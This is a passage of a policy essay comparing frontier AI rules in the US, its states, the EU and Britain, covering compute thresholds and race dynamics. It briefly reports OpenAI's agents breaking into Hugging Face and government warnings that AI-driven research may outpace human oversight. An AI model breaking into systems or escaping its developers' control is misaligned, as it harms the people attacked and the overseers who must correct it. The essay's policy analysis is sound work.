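Trump's order of 11 December 2025 therefore worked indirectly. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal funding. The stated aim was a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, thought that likely legal hurdles made the order's full effect uncertain. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination,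 according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The administration then published recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026, under seven headings that included child protection, free speech and the pre-emption of state laws (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*). The administration also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI. PJ Media (2026), a conservative site, contrasted this request with the new office New York was setting up.

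Members of Congress have since proposed several versions of a national rule. Around the time of the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. A Senate draft would let the federal government block releases, a power the June order disclaims. Conner describes the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and an AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in the summer, as early attempts at some of the safeguards he wants.

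The Congress elected in the November 2026 midterms meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, including H.R. 9925. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and restart the committee process. RAISE takes effect on 1 January, so unless the current Congress acts in the last weeks of its session, the next one will be debating whether to override two state laws already in force.

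#### One rule or many

Developers will not build a separate version of a frontier model for each state, so the strictest large state can set policy for the whole country, though voters elsewhere have no say. States also lack some of what they would need to judge the gravest risks. California's emergency office does not have the NSA's classified tests, and it cannot negotiate with China or Britain. If all fifty states wrote their own incident forms and deadlines, engineers would spend part of an emergency on paperwork, which would burden a small company more than Google.

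For frontier safety, though, the patchwork is so far mostly hypothetical. SB 53 and RAISE use the same thresholds, require similar documents and exempt small companies. The clearest conflict is between their deadlines for incident reports, and a developer can comply with both by meeting the shorter one. California's emergency office can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own.

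The main argument for state laws is that Congress has not acted. Altman told Axios that when he first testified in 2023 he expected Congress to set a "basic framework" for advanced AI, and three years later it had not. Federal policy first required reports, then dropped the requirement, and then introduced voluntary reviews under unpublished rules, all without a vote in Congress. State laws have been steadier, and their terms are public. A national law that kept the duties in SB 53 and added secure testing, which only the federal government can provide, would be better than two state laws and would justify some pre-emption of state law. But if Congress overrode the state laws before setting federal duties, it would remove the only American statutes that require frontier developers to publish and follow a safety policy.

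## The United Kingdom: testing without a statute

No British law requires a frontier developer to publish a safety policy, report an incident or let the government test a model. Existing regulators oversee the use of AI in their own sectors, while AISI studies the most capable models by agreement with the companies that build them. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on those companies, but neither of its two prime ministers since then has introduced a bill to do so.

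### Regulating uses and not models

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the UK's approach to the late 2010s, when ministers and parliamentary committees mostly wanted narrow rules for particular uses, or more study before any rules at all. After Brexit, Boris Johnson's government saw a chance to be more permissive than the EU. Its July 2022 policy paper asked regulators to focus on uses of AI and to prefer guidance to new legal duties. A March 2023 white paper kept this design. It created no new regulator and gave existing ones five principles to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions.

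Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to screen loan applicants, and the model unfairly rejects some of them. The financial and data protection regulators can both pursue the bank. But no regulator is responsible for supervising the company that trained the model, even if the model can also help a criminal break into the bank's computers.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights identified a related problem. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses often have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks. This matters most for frontier models, because one model can underlie thousands of products, and each regulator deals only with the few in its own sector.

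### The promised bill

Ritchie and colleagues describe how ChatGPT raised doubts about whether this was enough. Rishi Sunak's government responded by creating AISI and hosting the Bletchley summit but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models. Labour's 2024 manifesto then promised "binding regulation" for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment (Rough, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2026).

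Keir Starmer's government shifted the emphasis towards growth and national security. In January 2025 it published a plan for exploiting AI's economic opportunities, and a month later it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. The new focus probably made a statute seem less urgent, since security officials are used to working with companies through confidential agreements. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give ministers one relevant power, to make regulations on AI safety. The power is aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, and Rough found that ministers had not used it by October.

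Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Her complaint is somewhat relevant to the question of voluntary commitments, because a system that relies on good relations with companies also needs some independence from them.

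The government announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents but did not commit to a law. Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Britain had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and compulsory measures before release (Wingate, 2026). In October the AI Security Institute offered to help the industry develop better practices that might later inform formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

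### Two committees with different bills in mind

People who call for "an AI bill" in Britain may mean very different laws. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which reported on 14 September, was mainly worried about harms that are already happening. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and facial recognition in public places without consent. It wants a law that bans the most dangerous uses, regulates others according to risk and moves responsibility towards developers. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator to set and enforce policy. The government missed the 14 November deadline to reply and has not introduced a bill.

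Byrne's committee began with frontier models. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, and then put their evidence to the companies, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes. Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British arrangements:

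- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- too few controls on training, containment and the internal use of unreleased models
- no required safety evidence before release
- no compulsory incident reporting
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models
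- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when it thinks a model is more dangerous than the developer does.

A frontier law aimed at a handful of companies would be much shorter than the one the human rights committee wants, which would cover employers, police forces and prisons. A combined bill would attract more supporters but also more opponents, and Parliament would probably take longer over it. Neither law would replace the other. For example, a power to stop a dangerous model would not help a worker whom an algorithm wrongly flags for discipline.

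### AISI's letter and the Prime Minister's answer

On 29 November AISI's directors gave Burnham a much blunter warning than the institute usually makes in public. They wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development, but that it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

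The possible end point is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes a feedback loop in which better AI can do more research and that research can produce better AI. For now, agents write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge the results. If the loop speeds up, dangerous abilities in hacking or biology could emerge before anyone has measured them or tested safeguards against them. The institute also says there are reasons progress could slow.

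The letter's starkest warnings are about safety techniques. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They added that, as development becomes more automated, there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. One sign of how far automation has gone is that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

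This is a serious statement from a government's own testers, although it doesn't predict that the techniques will fail. It weakens the case for a law based only on pre-release tests. If AI agents can cause harm while helping to build the next model, as the Hugging Face incident suggests, testing the finished model comes too late to prevent that harm.

*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Burnham told MPs AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to do significant harm. His main remedy is an international agreement on a set of principles, the Manchester Compact, which he wants countries to reach while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the agreement would come before any dedicated British law.

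The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, to pursue the technology's benefits and manage its dangers. The Budget had added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money must fund frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement does not say how much AISI will get. Burnham also asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by AISI, but they are free to decline.

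### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government intends to pass a related bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it regulates the organisations that attackers target. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All of these organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face tougher fines for neglecting security.

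If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would therefore have to report the attack. None of the measures listed by the Prime Minister's Office would make the agent's developer report it, or give AISI access to the model. The bill would cover a data centre that runs a frontier model because data centres are important infrastructure, whatever the model can do.

The bill would also not have covered the attack that made the subject urgent. In late November someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. The government plans an amendment, but it would only commit ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The bill is no substitute for the law that Labour promised, but it is still worth passing because better defences help against every attacker,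 including one who uses an open-weight model that no British regulator could withdraw.

### Would a frontier statute help?

Ritchie and colleagues, from the research centre GovAI, proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Such a law states the result a developer must achieve, such as keeping severe risks low, and leaves the regulator to decide what is good enough. This approach suits the field because, according to AISI, nobody has a reliable technique to write into a statute. The drawback is that companies would not know what the law required until the regulator published guidance, much as Article 55 of the EU's AI Act needed a code of practice.

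According to the paper, Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. This weak position is the strongest argument against a British statute. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and a developer that disliked British rules could launch late in Britain or not at all. British users would lose the model, AISI might lose early access to it, and the rest of the world would be no safer.

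Narayan made a different argument at Labour's conference in the autumn. He said that Britain did not have the energy or data centres to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can train on material that it owns or licenses, and one that copies without permission mostly risks a civil lawsuit from the owners.

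Even if Narayan were right about copyright, copyright law would be a poor safety rule. When Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law may therefore encourage companies to train their models abroad without making those models any safer for people in Britain to use.

Jurisdiction limits some of the business committee's proposals much more than others. Britain could do little about training runs in California, or about a Chinese open-weight model once copies are online. It could, however, require companies that sell models in Britain to give AISI access and report serious incidents that affect people there. It could also protect whistleblowers who work in Britain, including those at London-based Google DeepMind. It could put AISI into law so that a later government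 could not quietly close it.

A modest law along these lines would probably not drive companies away. The largest American developers already give similar information to the European Union and California, so leaving Britain to avoid reporting it there too would make little commercial sense. A power to halt deployment is harder to judge, because it would be useful in an emergency but is also the power most likely to make a company hesitate before launching in Britain.

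A better objection is that companies may show AISI less if its findings can lead to a fine. Giving enforcement to a separate regulator would help only partly, because the regulator would want to see AISI's results. But the EU's experience suggests that voluntary cooperation also has limits. When the AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient, it could send formal requests. In the same position, AISI could only ask again. A British statute would not solve every access problem, however. When the US government cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models in June, a British right of access would have forced Anthropic to break either British or American law.

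Burnham's decision to put international principles first has some logic. Britain has more influence as the host of the G20 than as a regulator acting alone, and a law written now might not match what other countries agree. But the Manchester summit is not until November 2027, and principles on incident reporting or outside checks would still need a British law to bind anyone in Britain. If ministers wait for the summit to start drafting, they will have less than two years to pass that law before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029.

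## One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of about €2 billion trains a language model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. (Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and those are the active ones.) The usual formula gives the training compute:

**C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The model is the company's largest so far. Training it would take ten thousand A100 chips about 13 weeks at full speed. The company keeps the parameters on its own servers, plans to sell access in the United States, the EU and Britain, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

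The total is more than twice the EU threshold and about a quarter of the one in California and New York. Even at the low end of the Commission's 30% margin of error, 1.7 × 10²⁵, it is above the EU threshold. Training passes that threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens, but the company can predict this from its plans, so its two weeks to notify the Commission probably start before training does.

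The table covers only rules written for frontier or general-purpose models.

| | Before release | After a serious incident | If the company refuses | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, send a model report | Report to the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Fine of up to €60 million (3% of turnover) | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the company needs no prior approval |
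| US federal | Nothing compulsory; voluntary review if the NSA judges the model a "covered frontier model" | Nothing | No penalty in the executive order | The Commerce Department, if its use of export controls is lawful |
| California | Nothing, because the model is below 10²⁶ | Nothing | Does not arise | Nobody under SB 53 |
| New York (from January 2027) | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing | Does not arise | Nobody under RAISE |
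| UK | Nothing compulsory; AISI can test by agreement | Nothing from the developer | No penalty | Nobody under a frontier AI law |

Only the EU requires anything of this company. California also counts the operations used in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But the company would have to use another 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations on later training, more than three times as many as the original run used, before the state's law applied.

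The last column doesn't follow the pattern of the others. Washington requires nothing in advance, yet it is the only one of these governments to have forced a frontier model off the market. The company could correctly conclude that it has no duties under any American rule written for frontier models and still receive a letter like Howard Lutnick's.

### Changing one fact at a time

With ten times the compute (say, 632 billion active parameters and 63 trillion tokens), the total is 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations and both state laws apply. The company must publish a safety framework and a report on the model. It must also meet both states' deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and New York's starts when the company reasonably believes one has happened. The company may not operate the model in New York without first filing a disclosure, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB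 53*. This is the closest either law comes to requiring approval before deployment, but the filing covers corporate details, and the state does not use it to judge whether the model is safe.

Illinois has enacted a third law, which imposes much the same duties and adds audits, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Making the model ten times larger would change nothing in the EU, which has no higher tier for it, or in Britain. The federal review might start to apply if the extra training made the model better at hacking, because the NSA tests for that and doesn't consider compute.

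If the company had the original model but only €20 million in revenue, its EU duties would stay the same, because they depend on the model. The maximum fine would fall only to €15 million, three-quarters of the company's revenue, though a regulator would have trouble defending a fine of that size. The American states would still require nothing.

If the small company had also trained the larger model, it would have to give California a short public report and notice of serious incidents, but no safety framework. The state counts affiliates' revenue too, so a large company cannot avoid the framework requirement by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But the definition published by the California Department of Technology uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and a start-up can raise billions from investors before it earns anything. California's legislators knew about this gap, and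 they accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a further law.

Releasing a model's weights openly changes what the authorities can do more than what they require of the developer. The EU's systemic-risk duties still apply, but a recall would remove only the copies that hosts and customers agreed to delete. The federal review framework excludes open-weight models, and Britain has no rule. The case is realistic. In October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), as the most capable open-weight model on its cyber scale. Z.ai had published no safety framework by June and has not signed the EU's Code.

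Finally, suppose the company never releases the model and uses it only to help build the next one. It would be unclear whether the EU's duties apply, as it was for OpenAI's unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 covers internal use, but only of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 2.4 × 10²⁵, the company might have no duties to any government. This is concerning because AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister about this use of AI in November.

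### Do the thresholds catch the right models?

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to the total that California counts and cannot be explained by a narrower definition of compute.

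California and New York chose the 10²⁶ threshold to identify frontier models, but it misses most of a leading developer's models from 2026, which is a serious problem. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, so outsiders would have expected the threshold to cover more of them than it did.

The threshold may still cover Anthropic as a company. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not mean all, so the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, which requires it to publish a safety framework. But the duty to publish a report at release applies to each frontier model, so it would not cover a Claude model below the threshold. The threshold is therefore a better test for companies than for individual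 models, though it would still miss a company that reached the frontier through efficient training alone.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models, though "considerably less" is too vague to confirm this. The Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, a power neither state has for models under 10²⁶.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated partly because algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same ones. They estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, would take about 5 × 10²³ three years later (10²⁶ divided by 6³), a twentieth of even the EU's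 lower threshold. This calculation is rough because efficiency does not improve equally for every skill, but even a much slower rate would make fixed thresholds outdated.

Developers can also shift compute from training to use. A model that writes out long reasoning, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer, uses more compute each time someone runs it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model that answers in one pass would need 10²⁶ training operations to reach a capability, while a model that works this way needs only 10²⁴. Neither the EU nor the Biden threshold counts compute spent after training.

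Fixed thresholds can also capture too many models. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a growing number of models cross any given threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. An AI Office unit of about 40 people could not examine that many closely. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

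Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. It should rise as training runs grow if the aim is to watch the most advanced models of the day, as the EU's definition of systemic risk suggests. It should fall if the aim is to catch any model that could help someone make a pathogen, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. On Kaplan's figures, that would have removed most of the year's Claude models from the automatic presumption, which seems a bad result for either aim.

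People who want much stricter controls also disagree about where to set the compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposed international agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Two would prohibit the invented model outright, and the other two would license or monitor it.

### Other ways to draw the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. Compared with compute, every alternative is either better at identifying what deserves scrutiny but harder to measure, or the reverse.

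A threshold can also be set in money, which is easy to measure. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. But the cost of a training run falls as chips improve, and it depends on accounting choices, such as how a company that owns its chips prices their use. A revenue threshold is simpler still and spares small companies, but revenue indicates whether a company can afford the legal work of complying, not whether its models are dangerous. Such a threshold could miss a dangerous model trained by a well-funded laboratory with no customers and cover a harmless one trained by a profitable company.

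Capability tests measure danger much more directly than compute thresholds do. They would catch a capable model trained with too little compute to reach a threshold, and in principle they work for open and closed models alike. Their main weakness is that a developer can't run them until the model exists. A poor test can also give a dangerous model a low score. AISI's experiment with better tools showed that scores depend heavily on the testers' effort. The same model could therefore fall on either side of a legal threshold depending on who tested it, which would give companies a reason to test badly.

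Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in November 2026. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss (how badly the raw model predicts text) and would not cross a limit until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, while a count of operations does not. But it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan says a complete scheme would need to account for them.

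The sensible course is to use easily obtained measures to choose which models to test, then base the developer's obligations on the test results. This is consistent with the view of Heim and Koessler, who add that regulators should update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures. The EU's law already allows this approach. For the states, the simplest fix would be to require a release report for every highly capable model from a company that already counts as a large frontier developer, regardless of the model's compute. This would not cover newcomers, but it would close the gap that Kaplan's statement exposed.

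*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators rely on the compute figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to confirm them. A company could also stay under a compute threshold by training a smaller model on a large model's answers (distillation) or by splitting a training run across jurisdictions with separate reporting rules.

### How much the differences cost

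The evidence on compliance costs is thin. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report that Google's charitable arm paid for, cites collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. It argues that companies no longer know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. But those totals include rules unrelated to frontier safety, such as those on hiring software and government purchasing. For the invented company, the frontier rules amount to one set of European duties and, if its model were trained with ten times the compute, a few similar American documents.

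Much of California's law also codifies what large companies already claim to do, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. If the claims are true, the extra cost is mostly in reporting. But a small developer may have no safety team to do the work, and the EU makes no exception for small developers above the threshold.

Delayed releases would harm European users more than paperwork burdens companies. The clearest case of a developer withholding a model from the EU is still Meta's 2024 decision about Llama, which had more to do with privacy law than with the AI Act. The invented company needs no approval, so the Act would delay its launch only if it had not finished its tests and documents or feared what the Commission might do later. Such fear is possible but hard to detect from outside, because a company can give any reason it likes for a delay.

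Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the place with the weakest rules. Moving the training run would not help the invented company much, since the EU's duties depend on where it offers the model. If it stayed out of the EU market, it would have no duties under the rules in the table. Keeping the model internal would also help. In California, it could increase its compute fourfold and stay below the compute threshold. Documented cases of frontier developers moving to avoid a safety law are hard to find, perhaps because the rules are new and Europe is a large market to give up. The rules are weakest in their thresholds and definitions, which a company can exploit without moving.

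### The Brussels effect and company frameworks

The opposite of arbitrage is the "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. A company that wants to sell in Europe may apply European rules everywhere because keeping two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rule. Frontier models partly fit this pattern. The company trains one model and tests it once, so if European duties lead it to find and fix a weakness, customers in London and Texas benefit too. But access to a model is easy to divide by country, as the events of June showed. Information is also easy to divide, since a company that reports an incident to the AI Office is not required to send AISI a copy.

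Governments also copy each other. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a "Sacramento Effect" in which New York rewrote its law to match California's, through an amendment that appeared in January 2026 and became law in March. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three state laws are together moving American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's Act. That slightly overstates the similarity, because no state can demand access to a model or recall it. California may come closer to the EU's Act. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has not enacted these proposals, but if it did, the invented model could be subject to duties in California at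 its original size.

For now, the regimes are most alike on safety frameworks. The EU's Code, the state laws and the Seoul commitments all call for companies to write their own, so a company can write a single document, adjust it for each government, and run its model in much the same way everywhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on publishing these frameworks despite the political split over regulation, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws already passed.

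This makes the legal differences matter less than the table suggests for a careful company, but not much less for a careless one. The frameworks are similar in form, but each company still chooses how much risk to accept, and the low scores from Stelling and colleagues show how little a framework can contain. In the EU, a regulator can demand a better framework. California requires a company to follow the framework it has published, whereas a company in Britain can decide not to follow its own.

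### Room to experiment, or room to slip through

Nobody yet knows which rules work, and that is a good reason to try several. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to resolve this dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that compulsory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A single world standard written in 2023 might well have fixed the threshold at 10²⁶, and Kaplan's figures show that this threshold would now be badly outdated.

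Many of this experiment's results are hidden, though, so people can't compare them. Companies' reports to the AI Office are confidential, and the White House has not published its review framework. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law, according to a summary by the California Legislature. The experiment also has no clean control group, because the same few companies operate under all the regimes. If the Brussels effect makes a model safer in Britain, Britain's lack of a law will look better than it is. Researchers could still compare some things, such as how many incidents each government hears about and how quickly. Officials could publish those figures without naming anyone.

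Trying different rules in different places is also a poor way to learn about irreversible mistakes. Governments can compare New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident with California's 15 days and adopt the better one later, but they cannot recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. The gaps also affect people outside the places that chose weaker rules. If the invented company sold its model in Texas and London but not in the EU, someone could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, and the AI Office would have no clear right to inspect the model.

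## Why countries under-invest in a shared risk

When lawmakers in Texas or London decide how much safety to require of AI developers, they give little weight to how those rules would protect a hospital in Lyon. Economists call this protection a public good because people benefit from it even if they did not contribute to it. Governments tend to provide too little of such goods, and the size of the shortfall depends on how different countries' efforts combine.

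### Free riding

Suppose a safeguard, such as compulsory testing before release, costs a country $10 billion and reduces the whole world's expected loss by $100 billion. A country that would bear 5% of the loss gains only $5 billion, so it declines. If twenty such countries all adopted the safeguard, the world's expected loss would fall by $2 trillion, and each country would be $90 billion better off after paying its own costs. But a country that let the other nineteen pay would gain $95 billion without spending anything, so each has a reason to back out.

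A country that would bear 30% of the loss gains 30 from a safeguard worth 100 to the world, so it has reason to act alone if the safeguard costs less than 30. This is why large countries often pay for things that also benefit small ones. But they still invest too little. The same country would turn down a safeguard that cost 10 and saved the world 30, because its own share of the benefit would be only 9.

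Benefits and burdens are split unevenly within a country, and the companies that carry the burden have lobbyists, which makes under-investment worse. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that preparing for AI failures benefits many people a little, while the burden falls on the few who must slow development, narrow a release or keep spare capacity for emergencies.

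### Weakest links and best shots

The sum above assumes that each country's safeguard adds the same amount. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that public goods can also depend on the smallest or largest contribution. The economist Scott Barrett later applied this distinction to states.

Frontier safety is partly a weakest-link problem. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

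**1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%**

If one of them becomes careless and its risk rises to 10%, the total is

**1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.90) ≈ 17.8%**

Both figures assume that the developers' failures are independent. They may not be, because companies copy each other's methods and could share a flaw. If the ten developers with a 1% chance of failure could only fail together, the chance of a disaster would be 1%, but it would involve all ten.

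The nine careful developers still add to the risk, but even if they became perfectly safe, the total could not fall below 10%. Bringing the careless developer back to 1% cuts the total by about 8 percentage points, while making one of the careful ones perfectly safe cuts it by less than one. A rich government might therefore protect its own citizens better by paying for safety in another country.

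Hirshleifer found that people under-provide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can rely on others to make up for what they don't contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. I would be cautious about applying it to AI, where the weakest link may be a developer that does not believe in the danger.

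A best-shot good is one that a single leader can supply for everyone, such as a system for deflecting asteroids. The AI equivalent would be a reliable technique for making models do what their developers intend, which AISI's directors say nobody has. One laboratory could find and publish it without a treaty. Hirshleifer found that such goods are the most under-provided, because everyone can wait for someone else to supply them. Once the technique existed, the weakest-link problem would return, because it would not protect anyone from a developer that didn't use it.

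### The race to be first

Free riders neglect safety to save money, while developers in a race do so to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

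If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams settle on the same safety level:

**s = μ / (e × n)**, up to a maximum of 1

The formula comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting safety slightly. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal.

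With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

More surprisingly, information makes things worse. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival just behind it cuts corners to stay ahead. (Extra competitors can reduce the risk in one case, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength, because a weak team is then less likely to win.)

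Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose once, with no chance to respond to the others, whereas real developers release several models a year and watch each other closely, so the result does not show that laboratories should keep secrets. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

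If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and evenly matched firms can pause until safety catches up. At levels in between, either racing or pausing can sustain itself, so the firms' expectations matter. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and reacts. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Their model seems the better guide to a contest that lasts for years, and it supports openness about unreleased models.

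### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

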